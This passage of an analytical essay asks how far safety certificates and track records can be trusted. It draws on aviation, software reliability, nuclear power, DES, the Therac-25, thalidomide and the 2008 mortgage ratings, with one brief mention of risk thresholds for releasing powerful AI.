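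The sociologist Diane Vaughan partly answers the objection by studying ordinary decisions. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she reconstructed NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, almost all of which preceded successful flights. Engineers repeatedly found damage, treated it as a warning, analysed it and then accepted it, usually within the rules. She also found the phrase "acceptable risk" in the paperwork for other shuttle parts. Her work shows that the habit of accepting damage existed before anyone knew it would end in disaster. But it covers a single agency, so it can't show how often the same habit is harmless elsewhere.

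### When one failure outweighs the rest

Counting successes works well when failures are all about the same size. Suppose a regulator certifies 1,000 products. The 999 it certified correctly save ten lives each, or 9,990 in all. The other one kills 50,000 people. The regulator was right 99.9% of the time, but the 1,000 products together killed about 40,000 more people than they saved.

Now suppose a second regulator is wrong ten times in 1,000, ten times as often as the first, but each mistake kills only 100 people. Its 990 good certificates save 9,900 lives and its ten mistakes kill 1,000 people, so it saves 8,900 lives overall and does far more good than the first regulator.

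The record can also look perfect for a long time. If each of the first regulator's certificates had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the first 500 would have a 61% chance of causing none. Anyone who averaged the results then would probably find 5,000 lives saved and none lost.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies this reasoning to AI. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, with seven lives at stake. The paper argues that a technology that might threaten all of humanity should meet a much stricter standard. It suggests a very crude upper limit equal to the risk of a serious airline accident, which it puts at about one per ten million flights.

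This comparison measures risk per flight, which is an awkward unit here. Airlines operate nearly 40 million flights a year, so a risk of one in ten million per flight still means several accidents a year. A decision to release a powerful AI system is more like the approval of a new aircraft type, which happens far less often. The comparison is still right that people should accept less risk when the possible loss is worse. But the severity of a failure only helps us decide how reliable a certificate needs to be, and we still have to find out whether it is that reliable.

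Focusing on severity can also lead to too much caution. A regulator who refused all 1,000 of the hypothetical products would prevent the disaster but lose the 9,990 lives that the others would save. If the failed product had killed 5,000 people instead of 50,000, refusing everything would have been the worse policy. So this argument depends on a credible estimate of the worst case, rather than an alarming story about what might happen.

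### Harms that nobody traces

Investigators look into every fatal airliner crash, but a drug can injure thousands of people without anyone connecting the injuries to it.

In 1947 the FDA approved diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, for preventing miscarriage, and by one estimate 4.8 million pregnant women in the United States took it. A randomised trial found in 1953 that it did not work, but doctors kept prescribing it and manufacturers kept promoting it. Ibarreta and Swan report in *The DES story* that when other researchers reanalysed the trial in 1978, they found that DES had increased the risks it was supposed to reduce.

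The drug also harmed some daughters of women who took it. In 1970 doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital reported seven young women with a vaginal cancer never before seen there at that age. The next year they compared eight patients with 32 similar women who did not have the cancer. Seven of the eight patients had been exposed to DES in the womb, and none of the 32 had. The FDA warned against using DES in pregnancy in November 1971, 24 years after approving it and 18 years after the trial.

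Ibarreta and Swan call the discovery a "fortuitous accident". The hospital had an unusually large number of exposed patients, because early supporters of DES had tried it there. Had those seven women gone to different hospitals, perhaps nobody would have noticed a pattern. The cancer affected only about one in 1,000 exposed daughters. Other harms were far more common, as the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* shows:

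| Risk by age 45 | Exposed daughters | Unexposed women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Infertility | 33% | 15% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 15% | 3% |
| Second-trimester miscarriage | 16% | 2% |
| Premature delivery | 53% | 18% |
| Death of a newborn | 8% | 1% |

These are common problems with many causes, so a doctor treating one of these women would have had little reason to ask what her mother took decades earlier. Researchers found these harms only because the rare cancer had led them to look, and without it DES might still be considered ineffective but safe.

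Drug regulators have become much stricter since then and now require good evidence that a drug works, which DES would probably have lacked. But Ibarreta and Swan warn that it is still hard to link a drug to a harm that appears years later or is already common. Counts of drug safety failures are therefore probably too low, though nobody can say by how much.

Anyone can imagine undetected failures behind a good record, so the argument needs a reason to expect them in the case at hand, such as harm that is slow or looks like ordinary bad luck. The argument is much weaker against counts of fatal airliner crashes, which people rarely overlook. But even in aviation, a crash count can't include a flaw that has not yet caused a crash. The 737's design already relied on Boeing's mistaken belief about how fuselage skin would tear when the FAA first certified it, and the aircraft flew for about 20 years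 before flight 243 exposed the mistake.

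## The view that the good record comes from experience in use

John Downer, who studies technology and regulation at the University of Bristol, thinks jetliners became safe largely because engineers learned from accidents such as Aloha flight 243. In *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) he accepts that jetliners are about as reliable as regulators predict. But he argues that the tests and calculations behind a type certificate did not make them reliable, and could not have shown in advance that they would be. He thinks regulators judge a new jetliner well because it differs so little from earlier ones.

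If Downer is right, the aviation record is good evidence about the next conventional airliner but poor evidence about certificates for anything unfamiliar. His book *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) concludes that understanding why jetliners rarely crash should make people more doubtful about other technologies that are supposed to be as reliable.

### Testing for a billion hours

Engineers would have to run a machine day and night for about 114,000 years without a failure to show by testing alone that it fails no more than once in a billion hours. Even then they could not be sure, because a machine that fails twice as often as the target allows would still have about a one-in-seven chance of passing.

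Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Ten copies would run for an average of 114,000 years before one failed, and 10,000 copies would run for 114 years. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

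Software doesn't wear out, but it fails because of design mistakes, which can go unnoticed until a particular combination of inputs arrives. A builder who isn't sure how much weight a beam will carry can use a thicker one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that programmers have no equivalent safeguard, because software failures are usually triggered by an odd combination of events rather than too much of something.

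Fixing bugs makes a program more reliable, but each gain takes longer than the last. Littlewood and Strigini analysed tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the expected time to the next one was about 289 units of running time, and total testing time was 22 times that. After 130 failures, the expected time had risen to 1,054 units, but total testing time was 70 times that. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from six experimental programs to the reliability that flight software needs, and estimated that the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

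When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, the airliner software standard in force set no maximum rate for software errors. The people who drafted it had concluded that no available method could justify such a number, so they gave guidance on good practice and documentation instead. British nuclear guidelines barred designers from ever assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

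### Multiplying small numbers

Engineers can't test a whole system enough to show that its chance of failure is one in a billion, so they test its parts and calculate the chance for the whole. The calculation depends on redundancy, which means fitting backups that can do the same job. Suppose a pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight, a rate that testing can measure. If an aircraft has two such pumps and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000 multiplied by 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

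The answer changes drastically if even a few failures have a cause that disables both pumps:

| Share of each pump's failures that disable both | Chance of losing both |
|---|---:|
| None | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

A third pump would hardly help. If 1% of failures disabled all three, the chance of losing them all would still be about 1 in a million, whereas multiplying their individual failure probabilities gives 1 in a trillion.

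*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes several such shared causes. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the plane had glided down out of the cloud. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as a faulty instrument. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff left the same seals out of all three engines, which then leaked oil in flight and failed.

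Backups can also add dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on a single engine but has very bad engines. Each fails on one flight in ten, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8% per flight. With four, it is about 3.9%, because the extra engines make an explosion more likely and the aircraft was already unlikely to lose both engines at once. Boeing has made the same argument, about far better engines, for giving the 777 two engines rather than four.

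Measuring how often backups fail together would require the same impossibly long tests that redundancy was supposed to avoid. Butler and Finelli imagine several versions of a program, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, any two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If two actually fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have a better than 90% chance of finding no joint failure, and engineers might well conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it was.

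Some software designers have asked separate teams to write the same program, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is likely in part because some inputs are harder than others, so where one team's program fails, another's will tend to fail too.

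### Firing birds at engines

Even the measured failure rate of a single part depends on how closely the test resembles real use. To check that a jet engine can withstand bird strikes, testers run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. They don't use thawed birds, because those have lost moisture. Experts have argued for years over which species to use, how many birds to fire and how fast. An engine built to withstand birds of less than 4 pounds may not survive a 20-pound swan. Birds also fly in flocks, so an aircraft that hits a bird with its left engine is more likely to hit another with its right.

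Each of these choices is a judgement about which features of the real world matter, and nobody can check them all. For most products this does little harm. A test that overlooks a problem arising once in 100,000 hours may still be good enough for a machine that is allowed to fail once every 10,000 hours. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, an essay on a more recent Boeing accident, Downer calls the climb from 99.99% reliability to 99.999% and beyond a "march of nines". With each extra nine, engineers have to anticipate conditions ten times rarer, and they are more likely to miss one.

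### Learning from the previous aircraft

By this reasoning nobody should be able to certify a jetliner to such high standards, yet jetliners are about as reliable as calculated. Downer explains this by arguing that regulators don't really rely on the calculations. They look at how earlier aircraft have performed, satisfy themselves that the design changes will do no harm, and expect the new aircraft to do about as well as the old. Armies judge the reliability of rifles in much the same way, by counting how often the rifles have failed.

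This works only if designs change slowly, as airliner designs have for decades. Spinardi and Slayton (2015), in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, describe the standard long-range airliner as a tube with swept wings, made mostly of aluminium, which manufacturers have changed only in small steps. The British firm Handley Page proposed an all-wing airliner and claimed that it would halve operating costs, but no airline has flown one. Manufacturers adopted fly-by-wire controls, in which a computer passes the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, only after air forces had used them for decades.

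Predicting how reliable an aircraft will be is easier than making it more reliable. A regulator with a long record of a mediocre aircraft could predict quite accurately that a near copy would be mediocre too. To improve on it, engineers must investigate failures and change the design. They learned from the Comet crashes, for example, that square windows concentrated stress at their corners, which pressure tests had not revealed. Boeing collects such lessons in an internal manual that its designers consult when planning a new jetliner. Many of the lessons are specific, such as how metal fatigues around a certain pattern of rivets in salty air, and would be useless for a very different aircraft. So a manufacturer that changes its designs too quickly also loses much of what it has learned.

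Even the Boeing 737's record is too short to confirm the one-in-a-billion figure for any single type of failure. Downer counts about 232 million 737 flights between 1976 and 2003. That average of more than 8 million a year seems too high for a period that began with a fairly small fleet, but the argument would hold with half as many. Even 232 million flights would have to last more than four hours on average to add up to a billion hours, and most 737 flights are shorter. The record is long enough to test the ceiling that matters more to a passenger, which is one catastrophe in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together.

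### Concorde's single crash

Downer's example of a jetliner whose design had little in common with others is Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. It cruised at 1,354 miles an hour, more than twice as fast as any airliner flying today, which required an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that the pilots could lower to see the runway. Only 14 Concordes entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, though many people remember the aircraft as very safe because it had only one serious accident in 27 years.

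In July 2000, an Air France Concorde crashed after taking off from Paris. An 18-inch strip of titanium on the runway had set off a chain of failures, and 113 people died, according to Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture*. At Concorde's rate of one fatal crash in 50,000 flights, or 20 per million, 232 million flights would have produced more than 4,600 fatal crashes. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional jetliners and that regulators should have refused to approve it.

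One crash can't support such a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one crash in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. The day before the accident, Concorde's fatal accident rate was zero. The crash is still some evidence against the aircraft, because a type that crashed on average once per million flights would have had only about a 5% chance of any crash in 50,000 flights.

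Runway debris could also damage a conventional airliner, but Downer notes that Concorde had more than one engine in each housing, which the rules forbid on other jetliners, and that this contributed to the accident. His wider argument doesn't depend on Concorde having been dangerous. When regulators certified it, they had no similar aircraft to compare it with, and 27 years of service did little to settle how safe it was.

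### Why reactors are harder to judge

Downer thinks it is misleading to compare nuclear safety with aviation safety, even though regulators in both fields use similar calculations and demand roughly similar reliability per hour. A manager of Chinese infrastructure projects made the comparison at a forum on nuclear energy and climate change, predicting that the methods that made flying safe would do the same for nuclear power.

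There are far fewer reactors than jetliners. About 400 were operating in 2011, before the Fukushima disaster. If all of them had run for 60 years without an accident, they would have logged about 210 million hours, or a fifth of a billion. Reactors also differ from one another more than jetliners do. Some use pressurised water, some boiling water and some gas, and each type has been through several generations. Even two plants of the same type and generation may differ, because builders adapt them to local risks such as floods and earthquakes. So nuclear regulators have to rely on tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do.

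The nuclear industry sometimes uses the variety of reactor designs to its advantage. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those designs were poor evidence about the safety of other plants. Downer replies that if accidents at one plant are irrelevant to the others, then so are its years of safe operation.

He can consistently call the nuclear record too thin to show how reliable reactors are and still cite it against the industry. A few meltdowns are enough to refute a prediction that they would almost never happen, but a few decades without any would not have been enough to confirm it. One estimate he gives is a serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, or one every seven or eight years with 400 reactors, which is far more often than official assessments had predicted.

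Downer advises planning for the possibility that the calculations are wrong. A 1957 US study examined the consequences of a major reactor accident, but analysts largely stopped studying those consequences after a 1975 study judged such accidents too improbable to matter. He suggests that analysts resume this work, and that governments reconsider both building several reactors on one site and evacuation plans that assume only small leaks.

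### New materials and new software

Boeing's 787 is a harder case for Downer than Concorde. Around 2000, carbon fibre made up no more than a fifth of any airliner, but Boeing planned to use it for nearly 60% of the 787, including the wings and fuselage. Slayton and Spinardi (2016), in *Radical innovation in scaling up*, found that many aviation engineers regarded this as a radical innovation. Downer answers that air forces had already used such materials for decades, and that calling this radical only shows how conservative the engineers are.

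That answer is too quick, because if every example of innovation counts as further proof of conservatism, nothing could count against his view. A better test is whether Boeing could tell from earlier experience how the new structure would behave, and in one important respect it couldn't. Spinardi and Slayton explain that manufacturers create a carbon fibre composite and the part made from it in a single process, so a much larger part is in effect a new material. In ground tests in June 2009, fasteners in the 787's wings failed to transfer the load properly and layers of carbon fibre separated, which Boeing's computer models had not predicted.

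The episode supports Downer's distrust of models, but a test also revealed a serious problem before any passenger was at risk. Airlines began flying the 787 in 2011, and it had no fatal crash until the Air India accident at Ahmedabad in 2025. In a preliminary report, investigators said both engines had lost their fuel supply just after take-off, which has no obvious connection with the carbon fibre.

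The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, depended on computers for its flight controls. According to *Design for Validation*, an official at the British regulator that certified it admitted that the agency could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Military experience with fly-by-wire helped only to a limited extent, because the A320's programs were new. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, or how much the success of one should raise confidence in another.

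Three A320s crashed in the type's first four years of service, killing 182 people, though investigators mainly blamed the crews' actions rather than faulty software. The A320 went on to become one of the world's most widely used airliners. A new design can therefore succeed without much of a service record, which counts against any prediction that such designs will usually fail. But Downer mainly claims that certifiers can't know beforehand whether a design will be reliable, and the regulator admitted that it didn't know this about the A320's software. The A320's later success is compatible with that claim, because a certificate can be right even when the certifier lacks the evidence to be sure of it.

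### Dividing the credit

Certification may also be partly responsible for the experience. According to MIT Technology Review, certification rules required the 787's wings to withstand 150% of the highest load the aircraft could ever be expected to meet. Rules like this make manufacturers look for weaknesses they might otherwise leave for airlines to discover. The 787 made its first flight 28 months late, partly because Boeing had to strengthen its structure.

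Certification also encourages manufacturers to keep their designs stable, because regulators can examine a new design much more closely than a small change to an old one. And it gives regulators a way to act on what they learn. After the Paris crash, the authorities withdrew Concorde's airworthiness certificate and grounded the whole fleet for over a year, until engineers had made extensive changes.

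However, manufacturers have strong reasons of their own to be careful. The 787 cost an estimated $16 billion to develop, and a reputation for crashing could ruin that investment. Manufacturers also spend far more time on a design than regulators do. A 1998 study by the US National Research Council, cited by Spinardi and Slayton, found that a manufacturer might spend several hundred times as many hours designing a large jet as the FAA had available to check it.

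There are no uncertified airliners to compare with certified ones, so nobody can properly separate the effect of certification from that of experience in use. Military aircraft are perhaps the closest comparison, and Downer says they are orders of magnitude less reliable than airliners. But air forces also adopt new technology sooner and accept more danger for better performance, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to civil certification.

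Downer calls rigorous analysis and oversight "undoubtedly vital", but argues that they stop being enough long before an aircraft reaches the reliability of a modern jetliner. This is a more modest claim than that certification does nothing, and the evidence supports it better.

Relying on earlier aircraft also has a weakness, because someone has to decide whether the new one is similar enough to them. Downer admits that no rule can perfectly define a "light modification". The 737 MAX belonged to a family with one of the longest service records in aviation, but two MAXs crashed within five months, which Downer traces to avoidable design mistakes.

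In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, apparently because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The need for those bolts was obvious without long experience in flight. Downer warns against drawing large conclusions from small samples, but he takes the accident as a sign that Boeing has become less careful. If he is right, the 737's long record is a weaker guide to the aircraft Boeing builds now, even where the design has hardly changed.

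## Whether the three famous cases were failures of certification

The Therac-25, thalidomide and the mortgage ratings of 2008 each count against certification only if a certifier wrongly approved the product. Both sides usually assume that one did. To check, we need to ask of each case who certified what, under which rules, whether the certificate was wrong, and how many other certificates like it there were.

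### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had the Therac-25 ready for sale in late 1982. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, five of them in the US. Three of the patients died of complications from the overdose.

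Two programming faults explain three of the accidents. If an operator corrected a mistyped setting within about eight seconds, the machine could fire a beam that didn't match the new setting. A counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass could also make the software skip a safety check. Leveson and Turner think the more basic mistake was building a machine that relied on software for safety.

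The FDA had not tested that software before the machine went on sale. The agency required only 510(k) clearance, which depends on equivalence to an older device. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, later criticised this route in *Medical Devices* (1989), which found that the FDA was passing most devices as equivalent to older ones without direct evidence that they were safe and effective.

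A clearance of this kind can be correct even if the device is faulty, as may have happened with Lora Lohr's pacemaker lead. The Therac-25's clearance is harder to defend in that way. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam from turning on in an unsafe state. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the computer instead. The Therac-20's software contained one of the same faults, but on that machine it only blew fuses. Interlocks were standard on such machines, so the Therac-25 was probably not as safe as whichever one the FDA compared it with.

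Users of medical accelerators had also trusted the record of earlier models. One medical physicist wrote afterwards that the machines' "hitherto excellent record" had reassured people in the field and perhaps spoiled them.

AECL made the most explicit false statements about the Therac-25's safety. After the overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch mechanism and told hospitals that the change had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn that winter, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that figure. In a 1983 safety analysis that left out programming errors, AECL had also put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100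 billion, without giving a reason for the number.

The FDA helped reassure hospitals, although the manufacturer's promise was not itself a certificate. The agency audited AECL's changes after the Hamilton accident, and hospitals were then told they could return to normal procedures. Four more overdoses followed. This was arguably a worse failure than the original clearance, because by then officials had a specific reason to examine the machine.

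Canadian officials did examine the Therac-25, and in November 1985 they told AECL to make several changes to comply with the country's radiation law. One was to stop operators from resuming treatment with a single keystroke after certain malfunctions. AECL only cut the number of times they could do so from five to three, and the matter was still unresolved when the machine in Tyler, Texas, overdosed two patients in the spring of 1986.

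The FDA learned of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. On 2 May 1986 it declared the Therac-25 defective and ordered AECL to produce a plan to correct it. But hospitals kept using the machine under interim instructions, and in January 1987 a second patient in Yakima received an overdose. In February the FDA asked AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine treatment. The FDA later rated the recall Class I, the most serious kind.

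By then officials had accepted that they could not find every fault in the software, so they insisted on hardware that would shut off the beam whatever the software did. Ed Miller, who ran the relevant FDA division, wrote that the agency couldn't be certain all the software problems were gone but was confident the new protections would prevent another catastrophe. This judgement was much more careful than the original clearance and was based on an actual examination of the machine.

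The size of the class depends on what we count. Doctors in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 over two years before the first accident there, so counting patients would have made it look quite safe. If we count clearances, the machine is one of many thousands. By the mid-1990s, according to MD+DI's *FDA Regulatory Programs*, the FDA was receiving about 5,000 notifications a year and clearing 98% of them. GAO counted 1,635 medical device recalls in fiscal years 1983–1988, and only 48 were Class I. But hospitals had no duty to report accidents until 1990, and Leveson and Turner cite an estimate that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

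### Thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957, and its promoters described it as completely safe. Doctors prescribed it for insomnia and gave it to thousands of pregnant women for morning sickness. Health Canada's *Fact Sheet* estimates that about 12,000 babies in 46 countries were born with birth defects because of it, and that only about 8,000 of them lived past their first birthday.

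Whether this was a failure of certification depends on the country. West Germany and Britain are usually described as having had no national safety review of new drugs before sale. If that is right, neither country had a certifier that could have failed. Doctors and patients there had relied on the manufacturer's word.

Canada did have a certifier, the Food and Drug Directorate. A company that wanted to sell a new drug had to file a submission with it, and a drug counted as new if experts did not yet generally recognise it as safe for its recommended use. The directorate accepted thalidomide twice, for the Merrell company in November 1960 and for Frank W. Horner, a Montreal firm, in October 1961. The dates appear in *Celgene Inc. and The Minister of Health* (2012), a Canadian Federal Court case in which Celgene sought the data protection that Canada gives to innovative drugs for a modern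 version of thalidomide. The health minister had refused because thalidomide had been approved half a century earlier.

Those two approvals were false assurances in the full sense. The directorate had to judge whether the drug was safe for its recommended use, and it was wrong. It also had some warning, since doctors had begun by 1959 to connect long-term use with numbness in the hands and feet, and during 1961, the year of the second approval, they began to link the drug with birth defects.

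In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA refused to approve thalidomide because the company could not supply the evidence she wanted, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada*. thalidomide.ca's *The Canadian Tragedy* adds that Canada authorised the drug on the same information that American officials had found insufficient. That information came from the German manufacturer, and apparently no independent researcher had studied the drug. If this account is correct, the Canadian officials can't easily claim that nobody could have done better, because Kelsey was able to refuse the drug for lack of evidence without predicting the birth defects.

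Thalidomide is unusually informative about certifiers because, unlike most refused products, it was widely used elsewhere, so we know that the refusal was right and roughly what it prevented. The protection was incomplete, because drug companies gave samples to American doctors under the guise of early clinical trials. The FDA was also not always so careful. It had approved DES in 1947 and was still letting doctors give it to pregnant women when it refused thalidomide.

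Canada was also slow to correct its mistake. Thalidomide was off the market in West Germany and Britain by the end of December 1961, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, but Canada's regulator did not act until March 1962. The Conversation's *We need answers to the thalidomide tragedy to ensure drug safety today* reports that the health minister, Waldo Monteith, denied any delay and called the early reports "sketchy". Canada had reviewed the drug, yet it stayed on sale there for about three months after it was withdrawn in two countries that probably had not reviewed it.

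In 1998 the FDA approved the drug for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict controls to prevent birth defects, and in 2010 Canada approved it for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells. These later approvals don't vindicate the directorate, because a risk that is unacceptable in a remedy for morning sickness may be worth taking to treat cancer.

To calculate a failure rate from Canada's mistake, we would need to know how many other drugs the directorate accepted under the same rules. People who cite thalidomide rarely give that number. They are more likely to give the number of victims or the number of countries with victims, which was 46, but neither is a count of failed certifications.

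### The mortgage ratings

Certifiers were undoubtedly involved in the 2008 crisis. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch had graded mortgage securities. Formally, their grades were only opinions about the chance of default or, in Moody's case, the expected loss. But *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) cites a survey in which 74% of American fund managers had to observe a minimum rating when they bought bonds. More than 100 US federal laws also referred to ratings, and banks could hold much less capital against highly rated securities. The top grade, AAA, was therefore used much like a safety certificate.

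A mortgage-backed security gives its owner a share of the payments on a pool of home loans. The bank that creates it divides these claims into layers called tranches. The lowest takes the first losses, and the top loses nothing until those below it are used up. The usual story of 2008 is that the rating agencies gave AAA grades to tranches of bad loans, and these tranches then collapsed.

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, checked this story against investors' losses. They assembled records of 143,232 securities from 8,615 deals. They limited their analysis to the roughly 99% that were ordinary mortgage securities without government backing, and added up the losses through 2013 on those issued up to 2008.

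About 87% of the securities by value were rated AAA, and these lost about 2.3% on average. AAA securities made from subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit, lost only 0.42%. About 75% of all AAA securities had almost no losses. Investors who held AAA securities earned 2.4% to 3.3% a year, depending on the value of the remaining loans. By comparison, ten-year US government bonds yielded 3% to 4% in 2008.

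The worst AAA losses were on securities backed by Alt-A loans, a category between prime and subprime that often lacked full paperwork. These securities lost 6.5%, against 1.3% for prime ones. Subprime AAA securities probably lost less than Alt-A ones because they had more protection. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, found that losses in a typical subprime pool had to reach 23% before the AAA tranches lost anything, compared with only 6% in prime and Alt-A pools.

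Losses on AAA securities also depended on when they were issued. Those issued before 2003 lost 0.02%, those from 2003–2005 lost 0.34%, and those from 2006–2008 lost 4.8%. Ospina and Uhlig suggest the larger losses were partly bad luck, because the later loans were made near the peak of house prices, but they also think the agencies lowered their standards.

### How a 2% loss can mean a wrong rating

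Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the misrating of AAA securities was "modest", by which they mean modest compared with the usual story. They accept that the losses were far larger than anyone should expect from a AAA bond. Moody's benchmark for AAA was an expected loss of 0.0055% over ten years. The securities lost about 400 times that on average, and the subprime ones lost less, about 76 times the benchmark.

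An expected loss is an average over everything that might happen, so one terrible decade doesn't prove that the rating was wrong. But if AAA mortgage securities lost 2.2% in a crisis like 2008 and nothing otherwise, the benchmark would be accurate only if such a crisis came in one decade out of 400, or once in 4,000 years. Nearly 10% of American homes were in foreclosure at the worst point of the Great Depression, less than 80 years before 2008, so it is hard to believe that such crises are that rare.

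A small loss can also do a lot of damage when people have relied on having no losses. Suppose a bank owns $100 of AAA securities and, because they are so safe, borrowed $98 to buy them. A 2.2% loss leaves the securities worth less than the bank's debt.

So the AAA grades as a class were too high, although most individual AAA securities paid out in full or nearly so. The grades below AAA were much worse. AA securities, which are supposed to be almost as safe, lost 33% on average, and BBB securities, the lowest that count as investment grade, lost 47%. MacKenzie compares the default rates that Standard & Poor's assumed over three years with what had happened by July 2009 to subprime securities issued in 2005–2007:

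| Grade | Assumed default rate | Actual default rate | Actual ÷ assumed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |

The overall losses look mild because the lower grades made up less than 14% of the market by value. Banks had used many of these lower-grade securities to build other financial products.

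### Securities made from other securities

To make a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) of this kind, a bank bought tranches of many mortgage securities, often those graded BBB, and pooled the payments from them. It then divided the pool into new tranches. The rating agencies graded most of these AAA because they assumed that the underlying securities were unlikely to fail together.

Ospina and Uhlig left CDOs out of their study. Cordell and colleagues identified 727 deals from 1999–2007, worth $641 billion, and estimated that write-downs would reach about $420 billion, or 65%. That figure covers every tranche, but losses that large must have reached the AAA tranches. In the types of CDO for which the paper gives averages, only about a quarter of the deal ranked below them. If that was typical, the AAA tranches must have lost about half their value even if the lower tranches lost everything.

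MacKenzie's figures on "events of default" confirm this. In a typical CDO, such an event meant that the value of the assets had fallen below the face value of the tranches originally rated AAA. It happened to about 30% of the CDOs issued in 2005, more than 70% of those from the second half of 2006, and more than 80% of those from 2007. CDOs from 2001–2003 did much better, partly because they held a wider mix of assets.

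Cordell and colleagues show how thin the safety margin was. The BBB tranches in a typical subprime pool lost everything once mortgage losses reached 8%, and in early 2007 most forecasts for those losses were between 3% and 5%. A CDO made of such tranches would therefore become worthless if losses were roughly twice the forecast, whereas the AAA tranches of the original mortgage securities could survive losses about five to eight times the forecast.

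The agencies had made the same kind of mistake as an engineer who multiplies the failure rates of two pumps without checking whether one fault could stop both. Their models used a correlation, a number that is 0 when securities fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. Standard & Poor's set it at 0.3 for subprime securities, and Moody's used a similar figure. But the mortgages behind these securities came from all over the country and the same few years, so a national fall in house prices would hit all of them at once.

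A few specialists at one rating agency apparently discovered this before the crash. In about 2006 they modelled the underlying mortgages directly, out of curiosity, and got a correlation of around 0.8. One of them told MacKenzie that they never wrote it up because they considered their method simplistic and weren't responsible for rating these CDOs. The sellers of the securities paid the agencies, and that incentive may have mattered too, but the mistake can be explained without dishonesty.

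Ospina and Uhlig point out that CDO losses only redistribute losses on the original mortgage securities, which is a reasonable objection to adding the two together. Side bets on the same bonds turned $64 billion of BBB subprime securities into $140 billion of CDO assets, so a single loss could be counted several times, often with a matching gain for someone else. But this doesn't make the ratings any more accurate. An investor who bought a AAA tranche of a 2007 CDO bought something certified as almost perfectly safe and probably lost much of the money.

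### The answers side by side

| Case | Certifier and rule | Was the certificate wrong? | Class it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, US | FDA: equivalent to an older machine | Probably, even as a finding of equivalence | One of thousands of device clearances a year |
| Thalidomide, Canada | Food and Drug Directorate: safe for its recommended use | Yes, twice | New drugs accepted around 1960, number unclear |
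| Thalidomide, US | FDA: refused for lack of evidence | No certificate, and the refusal was right | Drugs refused, number unclear |
| Thalidomide, West Germany and Britain | Apparently none | No certificate | None |
| AAA mortgage securities | Rating agencies: almost no expected loss | Too high as a class, though about 75% had practically no losses | $4.4 trillion issued up to 2008 |
| AAA tranches of CDOs | Rating agencies: almost no expected loss | Yes, for most of those issued in 2006–2007 | 727 deals worth $641 billion, including lower tranches |

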